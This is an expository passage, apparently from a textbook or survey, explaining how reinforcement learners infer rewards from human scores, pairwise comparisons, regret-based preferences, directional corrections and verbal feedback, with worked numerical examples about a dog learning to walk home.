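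Scores can also be turned into comparisons. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) pair up scored episodes and train the reward model to rank the higher-scoring one first, with more confidence when the gap is wider. A one-point gap sets the confidence at 94 per cent and an eight-point gap at 99.5 per cent. Three hundred scores yield 44,850 pairs, though these contain no more information than the scores. To keep teachers consistent, the interface shows four earlier episodes and their scores beside each new episode, and teachers can revise old scores. In a small test with people, about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated arm to press a button.

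### Eight people with their own scales

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with eight people, who rated clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping forward, or both. The participants chose how many rating classes to use, could add a lower class if they saw a worse clip, and could skip clips they were unsure about. They used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class.

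The researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings per person and task, once with R4 and once with the class method, then used each model to train robots. Measured by the simulator's own reward, the hopping robot's average return was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the class method, and the arm's was −27.7 with R4 and −44.6 with the class method. R4 therefore worked better with uneven, personal scales, although eight people are too few to show how well it would work with teachers in general.

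People often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings capture preferences the simulator's reward leaves out. That is plausible, since people rating the arm were instructed to prefer slow, controlled movements. But inconsistent ratings would produce the same pattern, and only repeated clips like those of Yu and colleagues could separate the two explanations. If people did value something the simulator's reward leaves out, that reward is also the wrong measure of how well the robots learned from them.

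All but the first three participants filled in a workload survey, which the researchers introduced partway through the study, and they reported an average of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The score suggests that rating clips is not hard work, but nobody filled in the same survey after giving binary marks or comparisons, so it doesn't show that ratings are easier than either.

### When it helps to discard the grade

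R4 keeps the order of the grades but ignores the distances between them. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that discarding even more information can help. They study how to recover the true ranking from graded comparisons, in which people say which of two items is better and by how much. Suppose three people find the second walk slightly better (+1 each) and a fourth finds the first walk far better (−4). The grades add up to −1, which favours the first walk, but the second wins three to one if we count only which walk each person prefers.

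Xu and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons, counting votes is less likely to give the wrong ranking than adding up grades. If each person prefers the better walk with probability 0.6, and grades from 1 to 4 are equally likely, adding up grades takes about 21 per cent more comparisons than counting votes to be equally reliable. If people instead give a 1 four-fifths of the time and a 4 the rest of the time, it takes about 59 per cent more, because a few extreme grades can outweigh many mild ones.

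The proof covers methods that add up grades or votes, and it doesn't allow ties. It also assumes that the true gap between two items affects only which one a person prefers. Once someone has chosen, they are as likely to say "much better" about a tiny gap as about a huge one. The size of a grade is then pure noise, so removing it helps. If each grade were instead the true gap plus normally distributed noise, counting votes would need about 57 per cent more comparisons than averaging grades when the gap is small. The result therefore applies to people who use strong words regardless of the gap, and does not show that grades are useless in general.

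The researchers also tested the idea on film ratings from the website MovieLens. For each pair of popular films, they used 70 per cent of the rating differences to predict which film the remaining people had rated higher. Counting votes predicted this significantly better than adding up the differences. But they tested only which film each person preferred, not by how much, and a majority vote is naturally suited to predicting that.

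### Thumbs first, comparisons later

If the owner gives two good walks a thumbs-up, the dog can't tell which was better. A comparison would show that, but if the owner compares two walks chosen at random, both may be terrible, and the answer then does little to help find the best one. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) combines binary marks with comparisons to pick the best few items from a large pool. After each answer, the algorithm chooses the next question according to how much it should reduce the expected loss from picking the wrong items, relative to the question's cost.

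In simulations with 10 to 160 items, the algorithm asked mostly for thumbs-up or thumbs-down marks in the first half of the budget, then moved to comparisons between items near the cut-off. Goldberger and Rudi measured how far the total value of the chosen items fell short of the best possible total. With marks alone, the shortfall was between 1.34 and 15.9 times as large as with marks and comparisons together.

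Comparisons alone did about as well as the mixture when a comparison was treated as twice as burdensome as a mark. When it was treated as three times as burdensome, the shortfall grew by 57 to 167 per cent with comparisons alone, but by only 43 to 88 per cent with the mixture, because the algorithm could switch to marks. No people took part, and the results depend on the assumption that marks are right 75 per cent of the time and comparisons 85 per cent.

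Mixing ratings and comparisons may not help when the goal is instead to recover the scores of all the items. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Benefits of Diversity* and found that ratings, comparisons and a mixture did almost equally well, with comparisons slightly ahead. They also describe a setting in which the mixture does better than either alone.

Goldberger and Rudi also tested teachers with different standards for a thumbs-up. The shortfall barely changed when half the teachers were stricter than the algorithm assumed and half were more lenient. Binary marks can therefore be useful when many people each give a few, provided that strict and lenient teachers are spread evenly over the items. With scores, a program like STEADY would need enough marks from each person to learn how that person uses the scale.

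### When the distances matter

Ranking the outcomes isn't enough to settle a choice that involves risk. Suppose the dog can either stop at the door every time or try a new route that ends half the time in a perfect walk and half the time in a trip through the garden. The new route averages 4 by the strict owner's scores, which is better than the 3 for stopping at the door, but 8.5 by the lenient owner's, which is worse than the 9. The owners rank every walk the same way but would want different behaviour, and neither R4 nor a vote could reveal this. A learner that has to weigh such risks needs grades, and equal distances between grades have to reflect equal differences in the teacher's judgment. Yu and colleagues doubt that they always do, since a person may not see the step from 3 to 5 as equal to the step from 5 to 7.

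When one teacher gives many judgments, numerical ratings are usually better than binary marks. Crowdworkers who gave ratings took only about half a minute longer over 200 clips than those who gave binary marks, and a designer can later convert ratings into binary marks but not the reverse. The cutoff for conversion has to fit the teacher, though, because using a cutoff of 5 for everyone gave slightly worse results than asking for good or bad directly. Binary marks are better when each teacher gives only a few judgments, or when the task has a natural yes-or-no answer, such as whether the robot pressed the button.

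## Comparing two behaviours

The strict owner and the lenient owner scored the four walks differently but put them in the same order. If a designer shows them two walks at a time and asks which was better, their answers agree, and neither needs a scoring scale. A learner that collects reward still needs numbers, so the designer has to infer a reward function from their choices.

Nearly everyone does this with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each walk has a hidden value for the teacher, who usually picks the walk with the higher value but sometimes slips. If the values are the walks' returns, $G_1$ and $G_2$, the probability that the teacher prefers the first walk is

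$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_1}+e^{G_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)}}.$$

With returns of 5 and 4, the probability that the teacher prefers the first walk is about 0.73. With 5 and 3 it is 0.88, and with 5 and 0 it is 0.993. Returns of 105 and 104 give 0.73 again, because only the difference between the returns matters. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins.

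To learn from choices, a program runs the formula in reverse. It puts the reward model's predicted returns in place of $G_1$ and $G_2$, then adjusts the model to make the teacher's actual choices as probable as possible, which means reducing the loss

$$-\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \log P(2 \succ 1)\right],$$

where the sum runs over all the pairs the teacher has judged. If the teacher preferred the first segment, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. For a tie, both are one half.

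Suppose the model predicts returns of 5 for the first walk and 4 for the second. If the teacher picks the first walk, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the predicted gap a little. If the teacher picks the second, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap by almost three times as much. The two effects balance when the teacher picks the first walk 73 per cent of the time, so the size of the gap depends on how consistent the teacher is. If the teacher always picks the first walk, training keeps widening the gap.

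Christiano and colleagues limited this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. The predicted probability then never exceeds 95 per cent, however large the gap. The assumption is also more realistic, since people occasionally press the wrong button even when the choice is obvious.

### Asking and training in turns

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the procedure into four phases. First, the learner acts while the program stores segments of its behaviour. Second, the teacher compares some pairs of segments. Third, the program fits the reward model to the teacher's answers. Fourth, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect the predicted reward. The new policy behaves differently, so it produces new segments to compare. The learner can practise for hours between questions without the teacher.

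Earlier researchers had used comparisons on small problems with a few hand-chosen features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for the policy and the reward model, and collected feedback on less than 1 per cent of the learner's behaviour. They asked people for 700 comparisons in each of eight simulated robot tasks and 5,500 in each of seven Atari games. Each comparison usually took three to five seconds, so each task or game needed between half an hour and five hours of a person's time.

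These tasks already had a written reward, which the researchers hid from the learner and used to measure its success. They also ran the method with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher hidden reward. In the robot tasks, a person's comparisons were between half as useful and just as useful as the program's. One robot, called Ant, was an exception and learned better from people, apparently because the instructions told them to favour clips in which it stood upright.

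The Atari results were more mixed. Training on people's comparisons often worked about as well as training on 40 per cent fewer comparisons from the program. In Qbert, the learner trained on people's comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, a learner that tries actions at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so it rarely gets the chance to learn that overtaking scores points. People favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the learner trained on their comparisons beat one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between tasks may be due to chance.

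In another test, the researchers asked for comparisons only at the beginning. In Pong, this sometimes produced a learner that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the same volley went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the learner pursued that part. In the standard version, the researchers therefore kept asking for comparisons throughout training, though less and less often.

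### Better first questions and reusable experience

An untrained robot mostly flails, so a teacher can say little about which of two attempts is better. The learning algorithms that Christiano and colleagues chose also discard experience soon after using it. This makes them robust to a changing reward model, but the robot needs a great deal of practice. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) tackled both problems in *PEBBLE*.

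The robot explores on its own before the teacher gets the first question. It earns a temporary reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen. The program measures this difference as the distance from the current state to one of its nearest neighbours in memory. This exploration gives the robot a varied set of movements to show the teacher when the questions begin.

After that, PEBBLE stores all of the robot's experience and recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. If an early model gave a step into the garden +0.2 and a later one gives it −1, the dog relearns from the old step using the new value. Deep COACH, by contrast, kept stored praise at its original value even after it had gone out of date. PEBBLE doesn't update the teacher's old comparisons, though, so they can still mislead it if the teacher's standards change. Lee and colleagues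 report better results than earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and object-handling tasks.

Some later methods can learn from comparisons without fitting a reward model. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the exponential of the return in the Bradley–Terry formula with the policy's probability of producing a segment. In the simplest version, if the dog's policy produces a particular path walk with probability 0.3 and a particular garden walk with probability 0.1, the predicted chance that the owner prefers the path walk is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent. If the owner does prefer the path walk, training makes it more likely relative to the garden walk.

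Developers tune language models with the same basic method. People compare two answers to a prompt, a reward model learns to score answers, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that score higher. Here a segment is usually one complete answer.

### What the teacher is comparing

The standard formula assumes that the teacher adds up the rewards within each clip. Suppose every step in the yard earns −1 until the dog reaches the house, and stepping on a garden tile earns a further −10. Two clips begin with the dog in the top left corner. In the first, it walks right twice and ends up two steps from the house. In the second, it walks down twice and is back at the start tile, six steps from the house by the path. Both clips earn −2, so the formula predicts that the owner will choose at random, although almost any owner would prefer the first.

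Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) use a similar example in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, which here means how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The star marks values under the best policy. When every action has a predictable result, regret is the value of the first state, minus the rewards earned, minus the value of the last state. The dog's starting corner has a value of −4, so the first clip has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and the second has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. If the teacher prefers low regret, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the first clip a 98 per cent chance of being preferred.

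Regret also accounts for harm that hasn't happened yet. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall and another that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash. If the clips end before the first car hits the wall, it has lost nothing and has the higher return, but most people would prefer the second car's driving. The two readings also differ when luck is involved. A lottery winner has a high return, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are asked.

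To see which reading fits better, the researchers asked people to compare short routes of a delivery van on a grid of 100 cells. The van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and gains along the way. People learned these rules and drove the van themselves before judging it. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

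Predicting preferences from regret gave an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for return and 0.69 for tossing a coin. These losses mean that a typical choice had a predicted probability of about 57 per cent under regret, 54 under return and 50 under the coin. Regret describes the preferences better than return does, but neither predicts individual choices well. When the difference in reward between two clips stayed the same, people still tended to favour the one that left the van better placed, which shows more directly that they consider more than the reward within the clip.

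The researchers then fitted reward functions to these preferences and tested the resulting policies. With few preferences, the regret version achieved near-perfect driving more often than the return version. With many preferences, both did well, but the return version relied on a second batch of pairs that the researchers had collected specifically to improve it. Without that batch, it did worse than a van moving at random.

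Regret described people's answers better, even though the grid made only bad driving easy to spot and the best route was hard to work out from most cells. Judging by regret requires knowing how well the learner could have done, which seems hard for a teacher who can't name the right action, but a rough sense of whether the van was getting into a better or worse position may be enough. However, the people in this study had driven the van themselves, and a teacher judging a robot's backflip can't practise the movement in the robot's body.

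### Regret mistaken for reward

Most programs still assume that people judge by return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what such a program learns when people judge by regret instead. The "reward" it learns for a step is that step's advantage relative to the best policy, which is zero for the best step in any state and negative for every other step.

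In the yard, a step along the path towards the house gets 0, and a step back gets −2, because the dog wastes that step and needs another to return. A dog that collects these numbers can never earn more than zero in total, and earns zero only by taking the best step every time. Going back and forth loses 2 each round, so there is no positive reward cycle. The discount factor doesn't matter either, since the best future return is zero from every position. This helps explain why programs based on the return reading can work well with people who don't fit it.

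In practice the numbers contain errors, and even a uniform error can bring the loop back. If the model sets every number 1.5 too high, a step forward earns +1.5 and a step back −0.5, so each round trip earns +1. With no discounting, the dog will stay outside forever, although its owner never preferred a clip of it wandering. If the numbers are all too low, the dog will look for the quickest way to end the task, whether or not that means reaching the house.

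Knox and colleagues compared this reward collector with a learner that takes the step with the highest number, as TAMER does. They ran both 1,080 times in small grid worlds with simulated preferences. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the total reward around the most rewarding loop predicted which learner did better. So the errors were usually harmless, but they could prevent a learner from finishing its task or make it finish too soon.

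One remedy is to let clips continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero for each extra step. These steps give the model a fixed point of comparison, and in the experiments they moved the highest score in each state closer to zero, though not all the way. Developers of language models mostly avoid the difficulty by treating each answer as a separate task. Knox and colleagues point out that ignoring the rest of the conversation is justified under the regret reading, because the answer with the highest score is already the best in the long run, but not under the return reading.

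### Changing how people answer

A designer can also keep the formula and try to influence people to give preferences that match it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to do this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, again using the delivery game.

First, they displayed each clip's return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. About 40 people saw each kind of display, and another 42 saw neither. People's preferences moved towards whichever number they saw. A designer can't usually do this, because calculating either number requires the reward that the program is supposed to learn.

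The researchers next taught people to calculate either return or regret, with ten people in each group. Both groups' answers moved towards the formula they had learned. When the researchers taught people in the delivery game and then tested them in a new one, training in return still had an effect, but training in regret did not. They suspect that calculating regret had tired people out. Training in regret also had less room to improve answers, since untrained people's answers in the new game already fitted regret more closely than the answers of people trained in return fitted return.

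The third method changed only the wording of the question, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but statistically significant shift towards return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved answers towards regret, but that shift could have been due to chance. The groups are small, but the first result shows that the wording of the question can affect what a preference means. If a company changes the wording halfway through a project, it may fit one reward model to two kinds of answer.

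Answers that fit the return formula better don't always produce better reward functions. People who were trained to understand return within the same game followed the formula closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers did comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to limits on what comparisons of return can reveal.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparing the returns of clips of equal length doesn't determine the reward's zero point. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes both returns equally, so the predicted preference stays the same. A reward of −1 per step makes the dog go to the house as fast as possible, while +1 per step keeps it out for ever, but these comparisons can't distinguish the two rewards.

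Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the predicted rewards so that they averaged zero and by removing endings that depended on the learner's behaviour. A robot that fell over received a penalty and carried on, instead of ending the attempt. Adding a constant to the rewards then changes no decision, as in Knox and Stone's endless sessions. Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on regret avoid this problem. An unlimited supply of them always identifies a reward function whose best policies are the right ones, while an unlimited supply of preferences based on return may not.

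The scale of the rewards is also unclear, because the formula measures reward in units of the teacher's inconsistency. If the owner answers more carefully, the formula puts larger gaps between the same walks. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy. But risky choices depend on the relative sizes of the gaps, as they did with the two owners' ratings, and clear-cut answers give little information about those sizes.

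Knox and colleagues give the example of a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a teacher who judges by return and makes no mistakes prefers winning to the safe action, and the safe action to losing. If the teacher's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the teacher would choose the safe action over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 when it is 9. No teacher will answer enough questions to reveal the difference. A teacher who judges by regret would reveal whether the gamble is worth taking by saying whether it was a good decision, but would need to know the odds.

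Comparisons also give no direct information about behaviour that the teacher never sees. Suppose the owner compares path walks only with other path walks, and garden walks only with other garden walks. The designer could add 100 to the value of every garden walk without changing any prediction about these comparisons, so some comparisons have to link the two groups. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), the amount of data a learner needs depends on two factors, these links and how clearly teachers prefer one item to another. Without links, a neural network will still give any new walk a score, but the score depends on what the walk happens to resemble.

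The Bradley–Terry model can also be false. It implies that odds multiply, so if an owner prefers walk A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, the owner must prefer A to C by 9 to 1. But the owner might prefer A to B because A is faster, B to C because B is tidier, and C to A because the dog barks less on C, each by 3 to 1, and no set of scores can reproduce these preferences.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting the model then yields the scores whose predictions come closest to the teacher's actual preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If all three pairs appear equally often, the walks get equal scores and the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair. If the designer shows only A with B and B with C, the model fits the answers perfectly but predicts that the owner prefers A to C by 9 to 1, when the owner actually prefers C to A by 3 to 1. The designer's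 choice of pairs therefore partly determines which walk the learner treats as best.

### Which pairs to show

A thousand clips make almost half a million pairs, so a program has to choose which ones to ask about. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which the three disagreed most. Disagreement is a crude measure of uncertainty, and in some tasks this method worked less well than choosing pairs at random. Lee and colleagues added the option of asking about pairs for which the predicted preference is closest to 50 per cent.

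Reward models can average a prediction of 50 per cent because they disagree or because each gives both clips an equal chance of being preferred. Suppose three models give the first clip of one pair a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance, and all three give the first clip of another pair a 50 per cent chance. The teacher's answer for the first pair will help to show which model is wrong, but the answer for the second will not, because all three predictions are the same.

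A more careful method calculates how much the teacher's answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward. This is the current uncertainty about the answer, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the program knew which reward model was right. If the three models are equally plausible, an answer about the first pair provides about 0.35 bits and an answer about the second provides none. The subtraction lowers the score of pairs that the teacher would find too close to call, so the most informative questions also tend to be easier to answer.

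Pairs can be hard to judge for reasons that the calculation leaves out, such as clips that are too short to understand. Christiano and colleagues found that people took a while to grasp what was happening in very short clips, and that beyond a certain length, judging time grew in step with clip length. They used clips of roughly that length. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame.

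People may also overlook the difference that the program is asking about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee and carefully avoids a laptop, but pays little attention to how close the cup comes to a person. The robot detects which features the teacher neglected and discards what it had concluded about them. Its uncertainty is then greatest for those features, so questions about them are the most informative. Before each question, the robot also tells the teacher which features to focus on.

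In simulations, discarding the unreliable conclusions improved on the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, discarding these conclusions and giving explanations each helped significantly, and each made the other more effective. The simulated teachers followed the explanations perfectly, so the user study is better evidence that explanations work. The method needs a list of features that the robot can name, and in these experiments it started from demonstrations. Merker and colleagues say it could start from comparisons or corrections instead, which would suit a teacher who can't demonstrate.

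### Comparing whole groups

Teachers can also choose for themselves which behaviours to compare. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges up to about 200 clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviour close together. The teacher picks two groups of clips, removes any that don't belong, and says which group is better. Lines across the chart show earlier answers and suggest comparisons where the reward models disagree.

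The program turns each answer into several preferences. If the teacher prefers a group of eight clips to a group of five, the program forms eight pairs, using every clip at least once. When the researchers tried forming all 40 possible pairs instead, the learner often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning taught a simulated one-legged robot to move to the right, using this interface and ordinary pairs for 21 minutes each. The group interface produced 86.7 per cent more preferences than ordinary pairs. According to the task's true reward, 10.8 per cent of its preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8 per cent for ordinary pairs. It also led to the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, but a result at least that favourable would occur about one time in six if the two interfaces were equally good. The difference in average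 reward was not statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more efficient but harder to use.

The extra preferences don't represent as many extra judgements, because one answer about two groups counts as several preferences. To separate the quality of the preferences from their number, Kompatscher and colleagues simulated teachers who gave the same number with each method. The learners did worse than with ordinary pairs when the program chose the groups, and somewhat but not significantly better when the teacher chose groups that ranged from very bad to very good behaviour. The simulated teachers knew the true return of every clip when they chose, whereas a person has to watch the clips to find the good and bad ones.

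## Corrections and descriptions that stop short of the right action

An owner who prefers the second of two walks may know it was better because the dog kept further from the flowers. A comparison doesn't include that reason, so the learner has to work it out from many other pairs. Other kinds of feedback let the teacher give part of the reason without naming the right action.

A teacher can give a *directional correction*, such as "more to the left" or "slower". A correction that the teacher picks from a short menu is called a *relative cue*. Teachers can also mark the part of a segment that went wrong, or make a statement about a feature, such as "spilling is bad".

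### More to the left

Directional corrections only work for actions that lie on a scale, such as choosing a heading or a speed, and not for actions like sitting or barking. Suppose the dog now walks freely across a large lawn and chooses a heading in degrees, where a higher number means further left.

Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar designed corrective-advice COACH for this kind of feedback in 2015. It shares only its acronym with the COACH that treats marks as advantages. In the version that *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019) describes, the teacher's correction $h$ is +1 for more, −1 for less and 0 for no comment. After each comment, the program makes three calculations. For a single situation $s$ in which the dog takes action $a$, they are

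$$H(s) \leftarrow H(s) + \beta\,[h - H(s)], \qquad \alpha = |H(s)|, \qquad a \leftarrow a + \alpha\, h\, e.$$

$H(s)$ is a running estimate of the corrections the teacher gives in that situation, and β sets how quickly it changes. The designer chooses $e$, the largest distance that one correction can move the action.

Say β is 0.5, $e$ is 10 degrees and $H$ starts at zero. The owner says "left", so $H$ rises to 0.5 and the heading moves 5 degrees to the left. A second "left" raises $H$ to 0.75 and moves the heading another 7.5 degrees. If the owner then says "right", $H$ falls to −0.125 and the heading moves back only 1.25 degrees. The steps grow while the corrections agree, because the dog is probably still far from the right heading, and shrink after a reversal, because the dog has probably just passed that heading. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) gives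 a version that adds a small constant to α, so the heading still moves when $H$ is close to zero.

The full algorithm works with features of the situation, so a correction also changes the dog's heading in similar places. If an action has several parts, such as heading and speed, the teacher can correct each one separately. *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) keeps this separation in a version for neural networks, because the designer then doesn't need to know how the parts relate. But if a sharper turn also calls for a slower pace, the owner has to make both corrections.

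### A correction as a set of acceptable actions

Suppose the owner wants a heading of 38 degrees. The dog starts at 0, the owner says "left", and the program stores 10 degrees as the target. Once the dog reaches 30 degrees, learning from that correction again would pull it back towards 10. Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, trace the problem to the assumption that the corrected action is the right one. Programs built on this assumption often have to discard all but the latest corrections.

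The CLIC method treats a correction as ruling out some actions and leaving a set of acceptable ones. In its simplest form, if the learner took action $a^r$ and the correction points to $a^h$, the set contains every action that is at least as close to $a^h$ as to $a^r$. The first "left" rules out headings below 5 degrees, and this stays valid however much the dog improves. A second "left" at 30 degrees rules out everything below 35. If the dog overshoots to 45, a "right" from the owner rules out everything above 40. The three corrections together leave 35 to 40 degrees.

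This can go wrong when the learner's action is already close to the target. If the owner wanted 33 degrees, saying "left" at 30 would be correct, but the boundary at 35 would rule out 33. CLIC therefore has a setting that moves the boundary towards the learner's action, in this case from 35 degrees back to 30. When an action has many parts, ruling out half the possibilities still leaves many, so CLIC can also narrow the set to a cone around the direction the teacher gave. A wider cone suits a teacher who is less sure of the direction.

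To train the policy, the program samples some actions and scores how well each one fits the set. It multiplies the policy's current probability for each action by this score, rescales the results to get a target, and moves the policy towards that target. For example, if the policy puts 20 per cent of its probability inside the set, and actions score 0.9 inside and 0.1 outside, the target puts 69 per cent inside.

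Li and colleagues prove that, in a single situation with one connected range of right actions, corrections eventually leave only right actions if three conditions hold. The policy must keep trying actions that have not been ruled out, the teacher must have some chance of correcting each wrong action, and each correction must leave at least one right action available. On a real robot the same situation rarely recurs exactly, so the method also relies on the neural network to generalise.

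In four simulated robot tasks with directional corrections, CLIC succeeded in 93 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 39 per cent for the neural-network version of corrective-advice COACH. Part of the difference comes from CLIC's more flexible policy, since CLIC averaged 65 per cent with a simpler one. A method that learned only to prefer the corrected action to the original failed completely in three of the four tasks. In a separate test with two robot arms, CLIC succeeded 99 per cent of the time even though the teacher corrected only one arm at a time. The teacher in all these simulations was a program that calculated corrections from the right action, which it knew, so the results don't show how well people judge directions.

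### Learning to predict the cues

Corrective-advice COACH needs the teacher to be present for every correction. *CueLearner* instead trains a neural network to predict which way, and how far, the teacher would move an action. The network repeatedly adjusts the learner's proposed action until the changes become very small or it reaches a set number of rounds. The learner uses these adjusted actions in every second practice episode. It also receives an ordinary reward for success, so the cues only have to lead it to where it can find that reward.

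In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 cues reduced the practice the learner needed by about a third. The same reduction took five times as many right-or-wrong marks. For a four-legged robot finding its way to a goal, 350 to 500 cues were enough, compared with almost ten times as many marks. Programs gave the feedback in both comparisons. In a further test, the researchers gave the cues themselves, choosing from "already optimal", "anticlockwise" and "clockwise". They collected 500 cues in less than 40 minutes, and the resulting policy guided a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions.

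The cues were less useful for a trained robot that needed to change its behaviour a lot. In a building unlike its training environment, the robot reached its goal 68 per cent of the time without cues. With cues that could turn it by up to 180 degrees, the rate fell to 61 per cent and collisions rose from 4 to 21 per cent. A route-planning program that could make equally large turns reached the goal 93 per cent of the time. Better actions were therefore available, but the network hadn't learned to find them from the cues.

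### Marking the part that went wrong

Sometimes a teacher can see where something went wrong but not how to fix it. The owner at the window might say only that the walk was fine until the dog reached the flowerbed, which helps narrow down which steps were mistakes.

In *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2022), teachers can switch between marking and correcting while a robot arm works. Each step starts with a weight of 1. If the arm goes wrong and the teacher can easily fix it, the teacher takes over the controls, and the corrected steps get extra weight. If the teacher can't easily fix it, they press a button, and later steps get a weight of 0 until they press it again. The program trains the policy to copy each step in proportion to its weight, so it ignores marked steps instead of teaching the robot to avoid them.

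Twelve people tried this in simulation, five on each of four tasks, after the robot had seen ten demonstrations. Average success rates ranged from 32 to 81 per cent with marking alone, from 80 to 92 per cent with corrections alone (in a version that also copied the uncorrected steps), and from 90 to 94 per cent with both. The less skilled teachers gained most from the button. These corrections did show the robot what to do, so marking was useful mainly when a teacher who could usually demonstrate the right action could not.

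### Garden tiles are bad

A statement about a feature, such as "garden tiles are bad", doesn't have to refer to anything the learner has done. To use it, the learner must recognise the feature, connect it with the teacher's words and work out its own route.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, turn free speech into such information by splitting each message into a sentiment and a set of features. The sentiment is a number for how positive or negative the words are. The features depend on what the message is about. "Good job" refers to everything the learner has just done, "top left would have been better" refers to what it would have met there, and "yellow is bad" refers only to yellow. The program then looks for a value for each feature that explains the sentiments, assuming that

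$$\text{sentiment} = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + \text{noise},$$

where $f_i$ counts how often feature $i$ occurs in what the message refers to, and $w_i$ is the value of that feature to the teacher.

Suppose the dog crosses three path tiles and one garden tile, and the owner says "bad dog", with a sentiment of −10. Then $3w_{\text{path}} + w_{\text{garden}} = -10$, which many pairs of values satisfy. A learner whose prior puts both values near zero, and which treats the message as accurate, will settle on −3 for the path and −1 for the garden. The path gets the lower value because the dog crossed more path tiles. If the owner then says "garden tiles are bad", also with a sentiment of −10, the garden's value must be −10 and the path's must be 0.

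To see how people use language when they can say anything, Sumers and colleagues paired up 208 people for a game. One player steered a robot for eight seconds to collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. The other, the teacher, could see the values and then typed messages to the player. Each pair played ten rounds. Teachers gave an evaluation in 63 per cent of rounds, a description in 34 per cent, and a message about what the player should have done in only 6 per cent. They mostly described the shapes at first and moved to praise as scores improved. They had enough information to work out the best set of shapes, but it was easier to say which shapes were good than to spell out the best set.

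Sumers and colleagues then replaced the human players with programs, all of which learned from live teachers. The best program also learned from what messages implied, and it performed nearly as well as the human players, even though the humans could see their scores.

In the game, the player could collect each shape only once, but in the yard, the dog can step on the same path tile any number of times. If the owner says "path tiles are good" and the program turns this into a positive reward, the dog has another positive reward cycle to exploit. Saying "garden tiles are bad" doesn't create this cycle, but it gives the dog no reason to go to the house.

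### Feedback as a choice between options

These kinds of feedback look too different to combine in one reward model, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, found a way to treat them all alike. Whatever the teacher does, the learner assumes that the teacher chose it from a set of options $C$, and that each option $c$ stands for some behaviour of the robot, written $\psi(c)$. If $r$ gives the total reward of a behaviour, the probability that the teacher chooses option $c^*$ is

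$$P(c^* \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}.$$

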